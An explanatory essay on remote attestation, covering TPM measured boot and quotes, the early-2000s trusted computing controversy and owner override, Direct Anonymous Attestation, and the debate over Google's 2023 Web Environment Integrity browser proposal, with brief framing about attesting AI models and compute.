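# What disputes over browser and device attestation teach about attesting AI systems and compute

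## How a machine proves to another what it is running

In remote attestation, a machine sends signed evidence of its hardware and software to a remote party, which uses it to decide how far to deal with the machine. A bank might refuse to transact with a machine whose state it cannot establish, and a hospital might withhold patient records from one. The remote party usually does not control the machine, and whoever does may want the evidence to be false, so the procedure cannot rely on that person's honesty.

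The first security chips built to support attestation, called Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), came into use in 2003, and Windows 11 requires a TPM. Attempts to use attestation on personal computers, web browsers and phones have met persistent opposition. AI companies and researchers now use it, or propose using it, to prove which model answered a query, where an AI chip is, or what a training run consisted of.

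The procedure uses hash functions, digital signatures and certificates. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Any change to the file gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. Only the holder of a private key can compute a digital signature on a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party or device. Certificates form chains in which each key signs the certificate for the next, starting from a root key that the checker already trusts.

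### Measuring software before it runs

A machine's operating system cannot reliably report its own condition, because if an intruder has altered it, it can return the answer a clean one would have given. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) calls this the "Lying Endpoint" problem. In the remedy it describes, each piece of software hashes the next piece before starting it and records the hash, called a measurement, where later software cannot alter it. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, and the bootloader then hashes the core of the operating system. A tampered operating system's hash is therefore recorded before that system executes its first instruction.

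The record sits in the TPM, which may be a separate chip or a protected mode of the main processor. Its registers have an unusual property: software can't write a value of its choice into them. It can only "extend" them, an operation that replaces the old value by a hash of the old value joined to the new measurement:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

After three measurements, a register that began at zero holds H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃). This short value depends on every measurement and on their order. Once a bad measurement has gone in, an intruder could restore the clean value only by finding an input that hashes to it, which is infeasible. In *Platform Configuration Registers*, Arthur and Challener give this as the reason for using a one-way hash. Restarting the machine clears these registers, but the measuring then starts again from the beginning.

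Nothing comes before the first link in the chain to measure it. That link belongs to the root of trust, the hardware and built-in keys on which the rest of an attestation depends. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard, states in its *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) that roots of trust "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". An outsider can use certificates from the manufacturers to see who built the root and who evaluated it.

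A TPM stores and signs the measurements that other components send it, but it doesn't inspect the machine itself. If the board's first-stage firmware is bad, the TPM will store and sign whatever that firmware supplies. Measurement alone also doesn't stop anything from running. The Trusted Computing Group designed the system so that a platform may enter any state, even an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately, and someone else then decides how to respond.

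Measuring everything from the firmware upwards is awkward on a rented server, where much of that software belongs to the cloud company. A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces how much has to be measured. It is an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that its contents stay encrypted in memory until the processor needs them. Intel and AMD both sell server processors with this feature. The processor can measure and attest to what the customer loaded into the protected area, so the customer no longer has to rely on the cloud company's operating system to keep the data private. The protection can now also cover some AI accelerators.

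### The exchange

The common vocabulary for attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334; Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the machine that produces evidence, the verifier that assesses it, and the relying party that acts on the result. One organisation can play several of these roles. A company checking its own laptops, for example, may well be both verifier and relying party.

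RFC 9334 calls the machine the "attester", but proposals for the web use that word for the party that vouches for the machine. In *Intent to Prototype* (Wiser, 2023), which announces a Google proposal for browsers, the attester is a service provided by the platform, usually by the operating system. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024), which describes a system of anonymous web tokens, states that its attester is RFC 9334's verifier. Here, "device" means the machine and "verifier" means the party judging it.

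With a TPM, the exchange runs as follows.

1. Before the device ships, its manufacturer provides it with a private attestation key, which never leaves the TPM, and a certificate for the matching public key. The software's supplier gives the verifier a signed list of the hashes to expect.
2. The device starts, and each layer measures the next.
3. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number, called a nonce.
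4. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce. Engineers call the result a quote. The device returns it with a log of the individual measurements, since a register on its own may combine thousands of them.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate chain and the nonce. It then recomputes the registers from the log to see that they match the signed values, and compares the log entries with its list of accepted ones.
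6. The relying party receives the verdict and decides what to allow.

The nonce stops a device from recording a good quote and replaying it after someone has tampered with the device. If the attestation key could sign any message, an intruder could also write a fake quote and have the TPM sign it. To prevent this, the TPM begins every genuine quote with a special marker and will not use that key to sign outside data that begins with the same marker.

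The messages can also travel by different routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result back and shows that result to one or more relying parties. In the background-check model, the device sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The relying party may therefore see the raw evidence, which can reveal a good deal about the device and its user.

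### A server with one changed driver

Suppose a hospital wants to process patient records on a rented server and runs its own verifier. Someone with access to the server has replaced the network card's start-up driver with a version that copies traffic elsewhere. The approved driver's hash begins with 7a1e, and the altered driver's hash begins with c402.

When the server restarts, its firmware hashes the network driver before running it and extends the result into a register. PCs conventionally use register 2 for add-in card drivers, so the registers for the basic firmware and the operating system's loader keep their usual values. The hospital's verifier sends a nonce and gets back a quote and a log. The signature is valid, the certificate leads back to a manufacturer the hospital accepts, the nonce matches, and the log reproduces the signed register values. But the log's entry for the network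 driver is c402, which isn't on the list, so the hospital sends no records.

If the intruder edits the log to show 7a1e, the log no longer matches the signed register. Editing the quote breaks its signature, and sending an old quote fails because it contains an old nonce. The intruder could instead forward the hospital's challenge to a clean server and present that server's quote as their own. Fedorkow and colleagues guard against this by having the manufacturer put the same serial number in two certificates, one for the key that identifies the device on the connection and one for the key that signs quotes. The serial number that comes with a borrowed quote then differs from the one in the connection's certificate.

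Suppose instead that the driver changed because its maker had fixed a security hole. The verifier would still refuse until someone added the new hash to the list, because the comparison detects any change, harmful or not. Accepting software by who signed it rather than by its exact hash reduces this upkeep, and the Trusted Computing Group allows for both. But reputable suppliers sometimes sign vulnerable code, and to reject one bad release, a verifier usually needs a record of both the signer and the hash.

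### What a valid attestation shows

A valid attestation shows only that a key the verifier recognises signed these measurements together with this nonce. Any further conclusion is an inference that depends on the root of trust. Someone who extracts the key from the hardware can sign whatever measurements they like, and real attacks have done this. Fedorkow and colleagues also warn of a cruder attack, in which a thief moves a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device and may make the counterfeit indistinguishable from the real device. They advise owners to protect their equipment physically.

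Even a sound attestation doesn't establish that the software is safe. The Trusted Computing Group defines trust as an expectation of behaviour, and adds that we expect a thief to behave like a thief. A hash identifies a program, but somebody still has to read the code or test it to decide whether it should handle patient records. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a cloud server's software hash is meaningful to a customer only once it is tied to something like an audit. If the operator must also publish its software in a log that it can't later rewrite, it can't deploy a malicious version without leaving a public record, though nobody is required to inspect that record.

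Approved software can also have undiscovered flaws, and discovering one does not change the software's hash. An attacker who exploits such a flaw in a running system may change only what is in memory, which leaves the start-up measurements unchanged.

The nonce proves that the signature is fresh, but the measurements it covers may be old. A server that started five months ago can return a newly signed quote about the software it loaded then. Some systems keep measuring after start-up, and Linux can hash programs as they launch. Continuously checking what is in memory is much harder, and Fedorkow and colleagues leave it out of their procedure. Birkholz and colleagues concede that a device's state might change immediately after it produces its evidence, however often the verifier asks. The verifier can only limit how old the evidence may be.

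### Who decides

In the hospital example, the technology alone determined very little. A manufacturer had made the key, and the hospital had adopted a list and chosen to refuse. Making keys, adopting lists and refusing are separate powers, and most disputes over attestation concern who holds them.

Whoever creates and certifies the root key, usually the maker of the chip or device, determines which hardware can produce recognised evidence. Whoever configures the verifier formally chooses the allowlist, meaning the hardware and software that pass. In practice the list often comes from the software's suppliers, and for network equipment the manufacturer typically provides both the keys and the reference values. The relying party decides how to act on the verdict, and may turn a device away, ask its user for further proof of identity, or do nothing. The Trusted Computing Group observes that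 attestations logged where nobody checks them have no effect on security.

It matters a great deal whether the device's owner has any of these powers. A company that runs its own routers can have all of them, because the procedure of Fedorkow and colleagues lets owners install their own attestation keys. Owners who don't want to rely on the manufacturer's keys when doing this can inspect the device in person first. Consumer devices usually don't give owners this control. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases the owner or user must not be able to extract or modify the keys, and give the user of a mobile phone as an example. This restriction keeps owners from forging evidence, but it also means that someone can buy a phone and have no say in what it reports about itself.

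The relying party may have less say than it appears to over which devices it accepts. One draft specification listed in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise evidence itself, which is why a verifier normally does it for them. A small website that wants to check its visitors' devices will use someone else's list of hashes rather than compile its own for every phone on the market, so a few verifiers could end up deciding which devices many sites accept.

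Critics of attestation on consumer devices have raised four objections.

- **Lock-in:** if services accept evidence rooted in only a few companies' keys, users and would-be competitors come to depend on those companies.
- **Exclusion of open software:** people who modify their operating system or build their own browser may find that no allowlist includes it, a danger that EFF's *WEI?*, an article from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, saw in Google's browser proposal.
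- **Loss of privacy:** a key unique to one device can let others connect its owner's activities across different services.
- **Weak protection against forgery:** determined cheats can steal keys or put approved devices to dishonest use, while ordinary users bear the restrictions.

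## The trusted computing dispute over who controls a computer's report about itself

Most of these objections date from an argument that began in 2002 over two related projects for personal computers. One was the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), which Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft had formed in 1999 to agree on a standard security chip, the TPM. The alliance became the Trusted Computing Group in 2003. The other was Palladium, Microsoft's plan to build a protected environment into Windows on top of such a chip. Microsoft renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base in January 2003.

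The TCPA's chip did fairly little by itself. It kept private keys and start-up measurements, and it could "seal" data. Sealing encrypts data, often another key, so that the chip will decrypt it only while its registers hold the same values as when the data was sealed. If a laptop seals its disk key this way, a thief who starts it from another operating system can't get the key. David Safford, an IBM researcher giving his own views in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA/Palladium/DRM* (2002), stressed that the chip only answers requests and cannot control which programs run.

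Palladium was much more ambitious. Microsoft (2003) described a small second operating system core, the nexus, which would run alongside Windows rather than underneath it. Programs written for the nexus would have memory that no other software, including Windows, could read, and sealed storage that only they could open. They would have a protected path to the keyboard and screen, and could attest their identity to other computers. Ordinary programs would run as before. Palladium needed new processors, chipsets and graphics hardware, as well as a new version of the TPM. Microsoft meant to include Palladium in the next version of Windows, code-named Longhorn.

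The vendors presented all this as protection for users and businesses. In *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance* (2002), Joe Pato of Hewlett-Packard gave the example of a company that admits a travelling employee's computer to its network only if the firewall and antivirus software are in order. John Manferdelli, who ran the Palladium unit, told an interviewer for Microsoft (2002) that Palladium would greatly reduce the risk from many viruses. He also said that the idea came from employees working on content protection for online films, a form of digital rights management (DRM), which is software that enforces a publisher's rules on someone else's machine. He maintained that neither technology required the other, but called Palladium a more trusted base for DRM. A year later Microsoft said that Palladium would not by itself prevent viruses, because Windows and anything infecting it would keep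 running as usual next to the nexus.

### The critics' case

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that trusted computing would move control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. His main worry was lock-in through file formats. Word could encrypt every document with keys that only Microsoft's products could obtain. Competition authorities might forbid that, so he gave a subtler case. A law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office in 2003 had to install the rival program, retrain its staff and convert its files. After five years of receiving protected documents from a thousand clients, it would also need a signed certificate from each client before it could move those files. Anderson also argued that a software company is worth roughly what it would cost all its customers to switch to a competitor,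 so a company that dominates a mature market has a strong reason to make switching harder.

Anderson also expected censorship. If a program takes its rules from an online server, whoever controls the server can change what happens to files already on people's machines. A court that found a paper defamatory could order the word processor's maker to delete every copy. Anderson thought the first orders would concern child abuse images and that libel claimants and dictators would follow. Owners could switch the system off, but the chip would then withhold the keys to their files. He warned that by 2008 the consequences of switching it off might be "simply intolerable".

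Anderson's opponents complained that he described things nobody had built. Safford, answering an earlier version of the FAQ, pointed out that the TCPA specification contained no list of approved hardware or revoked serial numbers. The FAQ's 2003 version describes the chip as passive and assigns those checks to the nexus. Microsoft replied that anyone could write software for the nexus without its approval, and that the design included no means of deleting files. It also acknowledged that an application could require a signed licence before it would run. The lock-in argument requires little more than that, since an application's maker could do the locking. For remote censorship, somebody would also have to write a program that checks for banned documents, and people would have to depend on that program.

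Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, objected on principle. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?* he asked whom a computer should obey, and renamed the project "treacherous computing". He imagined a manager sending an illegal instruction in an email that becomes unreadable after two weeks, or that a reporter's computer refuses to open. He also feared that some versions would prevent people from installing free operating systems. The TCPA's specifications didn't require that restriction, but another of his arguments didn't depend on them. If people needed a new machine to read the latest Word documents, many would switch when deciding individually, so he wanted the public to treat the matter as a collective choice.

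The most careful criticism came from Seth Schoen, EFF's staff technologist. *Trusted Computing* (2003) rejected the idea that the new PCs would refuse to run unapproved software, and accepted that isolated memory, sealed storage and protected input would all make computers safer. Schoen objected to attestation as designed because it would let others identify the software a person was running. At the time, some banks "required" Internet Explorer, and Microsoft's MSN site had briefly turned other browsers away. Users of those browsers got in by setting them to identify themselves as Internet Explorer. Samba, a free program that stands in for a Windows file server, exists because its developers worked out Microsoft's network protocol and imitated it. Both depend on the other side not knowing what software it is dealing with. Schoen called that uncertainty "normally a feature, not a bug", because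 a company that can't identify someone's software can't punish them for choosing it.

Developers of trusted computing answered that attestation was voluntary. Schoen agreed but thought this was beside the point, because a bank or website could refuse to serve anyone who declined it. A truthful report from the chip helps the owner when the recipient wants the same thing as the owner, such as to catch a virus, but the same report hurts the owner when the recipient wants to keep out a rival's browser.

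### Owner override

Schoen proposed letting owners make their computers give false reports about themselves. According to Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002), the idea followed a meeting at which people working on trusted computing had asked their critics how they would redesign it. Schoen described the mechanism in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*. An owner who is physically present at the machine could make the TPM put its genuine signature on a quote containing false register values of the owner's choice.

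Suppose a bank accepts only Internet Explorer on an unmodified copy of Windows, and a customer prefers Linux. The customer tells the TPM to sign the Windows values, and the bank's checks succeed. If a virus alters another customer's copy of Windows, that customer has not ordered a false report, so the quote shows the change and the bank can refuse the connection. Requiring the customer to be physically present to order a false report is meant to stop the virus from ordering one itself.

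The table follows Schoen's own account of what the override would keep and what it would end.

| Use | Attestation alone | Attestation with owner override |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting changes made without the owner's knowledge | Possible | Possible |
| A company checking computers that it owns and its staff use | Possible | Possible, because the company holds the owner's credentials |
| Stopping players from cheating in online games | Possible | Not possible |
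| Sending work or confidential data to a stranger's computer | Possible | Not possible without trusting the stranger |
| Protecting users from their own mistakes against their wishes | Possible | Difficult |
| A seller enforcing copying limits, forced upgrades or a ban on rival programs | Possible | Not possible |

Schoen admitted that the override would rule out some attractive uses, particularly in distributed computing. But PCs of the time couldn't support those uses anyway, so no one would lose anything they already had.

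*EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), a pseudonymous post on the blog Unlimited Freedom, replied that a report the owner can falsify is useless to anyone else. It compared the override to repairing digital certificates by letting anyone forge them, and suggested that EFF might as well ask for attestation to be removed. The post also disputed the override's benefit, because sealed storage, which Schoen wanted to keep, can tie a file to one program without attestation. And some services might exist only if their providers could protect their data, in which case the override would prevent those services rather than free them from restrictions.

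Stefan Bechtold, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, reached a similar view of the technique in *Owner Override* (2003). He thought it would fail to prevent some kinds of lock-in, since a service could still require a secret that only its own program can unseal. He also thought it would disable every legitimate service that must guard against dishonest users.

In a mailing-list message, *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card* (2003), Schoen conceded part of this, writing that once any TPM might have an override, the manufacturer's signature is no longer enough to make a TPM's reports believable. A false report might come from an attacker's own TPM rather than the customer's. The recipient needs a separate way to learn which key belongs to which machine. An IT manager who set up a company's computers has a way to do this, but a bank with millions of customers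 would have to build one.

The reply is right about a recipient who distrusts the owner, because an override lets the owner make the computer report anything. But it is too broad as a general claim, because a recipient who trusts the owner and knows the owner's key still learns whether somebody else has tampered with the machine. The underlying disagreement was over whether PCs should serve recipients who distrust the PCs' owners.

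Bechtold suggested leaving the reports truthful and regulating their use. A service could refuse a program for security reasons but not because a competitor made it. For example, AOL could not shut Yahoo's program out of its messaging network if that program was equally secure. Bechtold acknowledged that companies can easily present a commercial motive as a security one. A later proposal on the same site (Stanford CIS, 2004) would have let customers send a false report together with an encrypted true one. If a customer sued over a loss, the court could have the true report decrypted, and a customer who had used an unsupported program would bear the loss.

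The industry adopted none of these. The Trusted Computing Group drafted principles against "coercion", but EFF (2004) objected that they didn't specify which uses were acceptable, so hardly any company would recognise its own conduct as a breach. Vendors told Schoen that owners might be tricked into using an override, which is a real difficulty with any control that owners have.

### Proving a chip genuine without naming it

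The industry did act on the danger that a key unique to one device makes its owner traceable. In a TPM, that key is the endorsement key, which the manufacturer can certify. Jan Camenisch, an IBM cryptographer, explains in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (2007) why simpler remedies fall short. If manufacturers put the same secret key in every chip, the chips would be indistinguishable, but once someone extracted and published that key, nobody could tell a real TPM from a fake.

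The TCPA's first solution used a third party called a privacy certification authority. The chip shows its endorsement key to the authority, receives a certificate for a new attestation key, and shows websites only the new key. The authority has to take part in every transaction, yet be as secure as one that normally works offline. If it shares its records with a website, or the records leak to one, the website can identify the chip.

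Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which Ernie Brickell, Camenisch and Liqun Chen published in 2004, removes the authority from the transaction. The Trusted Computing Group adopted it for version 1.2 of the TPM. The chip generates a secret number, and an issuer such as the manufacturer signs a certificate for that number without seeing it. The chip can then prove to any verifier that it holds a certified secret without revealing the secret or the certificate.

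DAA builds on a simpler protocol by Claus Schnorr, which shows how such a proof works. The prover knows a secret x, and the verifier knows y = gˣ, in a mathematical setting where computing x from y is infeasible.

1. The prover picks a random number r and sends t = gʳ.
2. The verifier replies with a random number c.
3. The prover returns s = r − cx.
4. The verifier checks that t = gˢyᶜ.

The equation holds for an honest prover because the terms containing x cancel. The random r hides x, so the verifier learns nothing about x from s. An impostor could prepare a correct answer to one guessed value of c but would almost certainly fail on the value that arrives. DAA uses a longer proof of this kind that also covers the hidden certificate.

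This anonymity would also protect a thief who had copied f out of a chip. DAA therefore makes the chip send one more number, N = ζᶠ, where ζ (zeta) is a base number that both sides know, and prove that it computed N from its certified f. If a stolen f becomes public, every verifier can raise ζ to that power and reject any chip whose N matches.

How much privacy this leaves depends on how ζ is chosen. If the chip picks a new ζ at random each time, nobody can link two of its visits or detect a thousand machines sharing one stolen secret. If ζ is derived from the verifier's name, the chip gives that verifier the same N on every visit and gives a different website a different N. The verifier can then notice when one N is used suspiciously often. A thief who keeps the secret private and uses it sparingly can escape both checks.

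DAA also had weaknesses. Camenisch notes that the host computer carries all of the chip's messages, so malicious software there can attach an identifier to them. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, found a way for corrupt administrators to violate users' privacy. Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, in *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability*, showed that an insecure protocol could satisfy the early mathematical definitions of security for such schemes. Even a perfect version of DAA would not resolve Schoen's complaint. DAA hides which chip is reporting, but the report still covers the owner's software, and the issuer still decides whose chips get certificates.

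### What reached the PC

Microsoft scaled Palladium back before releasing it. BetaNews' *Longhorn to Feature Next-Gen Security* (2005) recalls that software and hardware companies had balked at rewriting applications for it, and that Microsoft admitted the poor reception in 2004. In May of that year, a product manager told Naraine (2004), in *Microsoft*, that the project was "alive and kicking". A year later, Engadget's *Microsoft scaling back Palladium in Longhorn* (2005) reported that Longhorn, the new version of Windows, would include little of Palladium except a feature called Secure Startup. Microsoft's Greg Sullivan told IT World Canada that this feature was the first part of the larger plan, and conceded that the full version would not be ready for Longhorn.

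Longhorn went on sale as Windows Vista, and Secure Startup became BitLocker, which encrypts the disk. BitLocker can have the TPM check the start-up files before Windows loads. The check happens inside the machine, and no outside company receives a report. BitLocker protects an owner's data if a laptop is stolen, a use Schoen had supported from the start. Microsoft later added measured start-up to Windows 8 and a form of attestation to Windows 8.1.

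The worst predictions for the PC did not come true. At the end of 2008, owners still did not have to leave a TPM switched on to read their documents. People can still install Linux, and rival word processors still open Word files. Publishers did restrict films and music, but Stallman wrote in a 2015 postscript that they had used other methods, and that the TPM had been "a total failure" for verifying DRM. He concluded that the TPMs then in PCs were not dangerous. Of the uses in Schoen's table, controlling cheating has come closest to happening, since some online games for Windows now require an enabled TPM.

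This doesn't show that the critics misjudged what companies would do with working attestation, because for years PCs didn't have it. Safford said in 2002 that IBM had never recorded its chips' endorsement keys because no customer had asked, so nobody could certify those chips as genuine. According to a 2006 mailing-list post, *TPM & disk crypto*, the available software could prove only which operating system a PC had started. A service that wanted proof that an application was safe might have had to make its customers restart into an operating system the service supplied. Microsoft said it revised Palladium because developers didn't want to rewrite their programs. Public opposition may also have contributed, but the record more strongly supports these practical reasons.

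Stallman changed his assessment in 2022, writing that the newer TPM 2.0 does support remote attestation and that the threat he had described twenty years earlier had become "terrifyingly real". His example of it in use came from Android phones rather than PCs. Some banking apps refuse to run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android, because Google's attestation service does not recognise it as an official version.

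## Web Environment Integrity, Google's 2023 proposal for browsers

Schoen had wanted websites to stay uncertain about what their visitors were running. For twenty years they mostly did, because users could still change how their browsers identified themselves. In April 2023, four Google engineers proposed giving sites a description that users could not change. *Web Environment Integrity Explainer* (Wiser, Benko and colleagues, 2023) described a new browser function, Web Environment Integrity (WEI), that would let a site request a signed token attesting to the device displaying its page.

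### What Google proposed

The engineers gave four main examples of sites that need to trust a visitor's machine. Advertisers pay for people to see their ads, but bots load the ads too. People with something to promote use automated accounts to make a post look popular. Players of an online game want to know that their opponents aren't using altered software. Some malicious apps imitate a bank's app to rob its customers, and the bank could detect these apps if it knew what software was sending it requests. A longer list added bulk account creation and password guessing.

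WEI offered one mechanism for all four examples, although the bank example differs from the other three in the way that had mattered to Schoen. In the bank example, the person holding the phone is the victim and wants the bank to know the truth, while in the other three that person may be the one cheating.

It worked in four steps.

1. The web page asks the verifier for an attestation and supplies a "content binding", which describes the request the page is about to make. The browser adds the site's domain name and hashes the result before passing it on.
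2. The verifier, usually a service belonging to the operating system, signs a token containing its description of the device and the hash.
3. The page sends the token to the site's server. The server checks that it trusts this verifier, that the signature is valid and that the hash matches the request.
4. If it wants more, the server can ask the verifier for further coarse information, such as whether the device has been unusually active.

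Suppose a ticket seller's page is about to submit an order. The hash covers the order's address, its session number and the seller's domain. Someone who intercepts the token can't use it for a different order, because the server would compute a different hash. If the server has just generated the session number, the binding also serves the same purpose as the nonce in a TPM quote. The verifier receives only the hash, so it does not get the page's address.

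The token would contain the verifier's name, for example "Google Play", and a verdict on whether the device was trustworthy. The engineers hadn't decided whether to add more detailed verdicts, the browser's name, or a way for a site to limit how often one device could be used. They ruled out any unique device identifier that sites could read.

The planned token would reveal less than some critics supposed. Looking back at WEI, EFF described attestation as a signed account of a device's hardware, software, plug-ins and settings, but the token includes no such inventory. A one-word verdict can still depend on all of those things. If someone's phone fails because they modified it, the verdict in effect discloses the modification.

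The proposal included several privacy measures to stop sites from using tokens to track people. Every field had to be coarse, such as low, medium or high rather than an exact score, so that many devices would share the same value. Browsers would separate tokens by site, keep those from private windows apart from the rest, and let users reset whatever state produced them. Wiser and colleagues also hoped to split the verifier's work between two organisations, one to judge the device and the other to issue the token after checking that the judgement was coarse enough. That split was still being researched, and for early experiments they would have relied on verifiers to declare publicly what they were attesting to.

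The Google team chose not to adopt Private Access Tokens, the more anonymous scheme that Apple and Cloudflare had already developed. Those tokens hide so much that a site can't tell the verifier about its mistakes, such as passing a bot or failing a person. The team expected attackers to keep adapting, and wanted to be able to inspect a limited number of attestations to find out what had gone wrong.

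### One genuine phone and many bots

Eric Rescorla, who had worked at Mozilla, gave the most thorough technical criticism in *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web*, a post on his blog Educated Guesswork. He framed it as a dilemma about how much the token should cover.

If the attestation covers only the device, it does little against ad fraud, fake engagement and cheating. In these cases the attacker owns the machine, so a valid token proves only that the attacker could afford one approved phone. A thousand bots can run in a data centre, each computing the content binding for its own request and sending it to the phone, which gets a token for that binding and sends it back. The binding stops an outsider from stealing a token, but it doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker requests the tokens through their own phone. As Rescorla points out, modern hardware is very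 fast, so one phone could supply a great many bots.

A rate limit makes this more expensive. The number of phones an attacker needs is the number of tokens wanted per day divided by the daily limit per phone. Suppose a fraudster wants a million ad views a day and can buy accepted phones for $100 each (these figures are invented). Without a limit, one phone is enough, since a phone that signs 20 tokens a second could produce 1.7 million a day. If the verifier allows each device 1,000 tokens a day, the fraudster needs 1,000 phones, costing $100,000. Spread over a year's use, that is only about 27 cents per thousand views. A limit of 100 tokens a day raises the price to about $2.74 per thousand.

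In the mailing-list discussion that followed Wiser's announcement of the project, Lauren Liberda wrote that solving CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that sites use to tell people from bots) cost no more than €2.80 a thousand. Liberda expected attestation tokens to be sold in the same way, though at an uncertain price. Tighter rate limits would raise that price, but they would also begin to affect real users. Rescorla notes that some users browse a great deal, and that the limit would be tricky to set. He concludes that rate limiting at best multiplies the attacker's costs. That might be useful against ad fraud, where each view earns very little.

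An attacker's cost also depends on the cheapest device that the verifier accepts. According to the minutes of a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) meeting, *Fighting Fraud without Fingerprinting*, Philipp Pfeiffenberger, one of the explainer's four authors, observed that a per-device limit on use costs an attacker more if the device costs $1,000 than if it costs $1. Site operators worried about fraud therefore have a reason to prefer visitors with expensive phones. At the same meeting of W3C, which develops web standards, Ben VanderSloot of Mozilla worried that scarce resources differ between countries and that users in some countries would count for less.

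Rate limits don't stop cheating in games, because a cheater plays at normal human speed on one genuine device and cheats through the software. To catch this, the token has to cover the browser as well as the device, and the site needs a list of browsers it accepts. That list creates the other side of the dilemma, because it excludes anyone who builds a browser from source or starts a company to make a new one. The operating system must also be locked down so that it can't tamper with the browser, which excludes most Linux users.

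Approving the browser by name would not be enough either. Firefox has hundreds of settings, and most browsers accept extensions that change how pages behave. Wiser and colleagues maintained that WEI would not interfere with settings or extensions, and that even a modified browser could request an attestation. Rescorla could not see how this would work, because a site might receive a token for a copy of Firefox with unknown modifications but couldn't rely on that copy to enforce the rules of a game. Modified software has to fail attestation if the token is to assure a site that the software will behave as expected. Otherwise, the token means much less than the list of uses implied.

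He thought advertising would decide the outcome. The explainer neither proposed nor ruled out using WEI to detect ad blockers. Sites that lose money to ad blocking would have a strong incentive to demand attestation of the whole browser.

To help new browsers, the engineers proposed requiring verifiers to serve every browser on the same terms. They also suggested that a published standard could set out what a browser must do for a verifier to recommend it. A new browser would then have to satisfy a few verifiers instead of every site on the web. This would be better than thousands of private allowlists, but the makers of operating systems, some of whom also make browsers, would decide which browsers to recommend.

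Even the closed version would not show that a person was present. Rick Byers, a senior member of Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, said in the mailing-list discussion that someone could plug a bot-controlled monitor, keyboard and mouse into a fully attested device. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, added that people can be hired cheaply on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

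The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the IETF's technical direction, later issued a statement that would have ruled out part of WEI. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), which took the statement to be a reaction to WEI, quotes the board as accepting attestation of a property of the client, such as the involvement of a human user, but opposing attestation that the client is using specific software. By Rescorla's argument, this distinction, though attractive, is hard to implement because a phone can attest its hardware and software, but the site still has to infer whether a human is using it.

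### Withholding tokens on purpose

Google's main safeguard against exclusion was the holdback. For a small percentage of device-site pairs, the platform would behave as though the device did not support WEI. A site that turned away visitors without tokens would also turn away some ordinary Chrome users, which the engineers expected would discourage sites from requiring tokens. In a later reply to critics on GitHub, copied in *Google employee responds to all the negative feedback WEI*, the team suggested a rate of "say 5% or 10%".

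In another hypothetical example, a site gets 1,000 visits, of which 100 come from bots with no tokens and 900 from people on eligible devices.

| Holdback rate | People without a token | All visits without a token | Share of those that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 5% | 45 | 145 | 69% |
| 10% | 90 | 190 | 53% |
| 50% | 450 | 550 | 18% |

With no holdback, every visit without a token comes from a bot. With a 5% holdback, a site that blocks all visits without tokens wrongly blocks 45 human visits for every 100 bot visits it stops. With a 10% holdback, it wrongly blocks 90. The error rate also depends on how common bots are. If only 10 of the 1,000 visits came from bots, a 5% holdback would leave about 60 visits without tokens, and 17% of those would be from bots.

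The site can still count its bots, which is the use the engineers wanted to preserve. If tokens are withheld from 5% of eligible visits, it receives 855 tokens from 1,000 visits. Those tokens represent 95% of eligible visits, so 900 visits must have been eligible and the other 100 came from something else. The site can't tell which of the 145 visits without tokens those 100 were. In practice, not all visits without tokens would be fraudulent, because some would come from people with old phones, modified phones or unsupported browsers.

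EFF argued that the holdback would not deter many sites, because they would accept losing a small percentage of visitors in order to choose everyone's browser. In the example, a site that blocks visits without a token under a 5% holdback keeps 855 of its 900 human visits. It might not lose the other 45 either, since EFF expected sites to tell people to reset their browser data until they got a token. If each reset carries a new 5% chance of getting no token, only about two of the 45 would still lack one after a single reset. EFF added that Google had a conflict of interest in setting the rate, because a low one would let its advertising business authenticate more clicks and charge more for them.

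The objection to raising the holdback rate is that bad actors could hide among the held-back visitors, as Wiser acknowledged in May. A device that would fail the check can simply send no attestation, and the site has to treat it like any honest user whose token the platform has withheld. Companies that sell fraud detection had already told the team that holdbacks would make WEI less valuable to them. Palmer thought holdbacks would cancel what little benefit WEI had and still not stop sites from shutting out particular browsers.

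Byers was more hopeful, and suggested starting with a large holdback and shrinking it only while there was evidence of benefit and none of harm. He also pointed out that bad actors could hide even without a holdback. If sites had to admit people whose browsers were too old or too new to support WEI, bots could pretend to be them. Justin Schuh, another participant in the discussion, thought the idea was a bit backwards. He argued that this kind of fraud happens in bulk, so sites could detect new patterns by sampling a modest share of traffic and wouldn't need a token from nearly every visitor.

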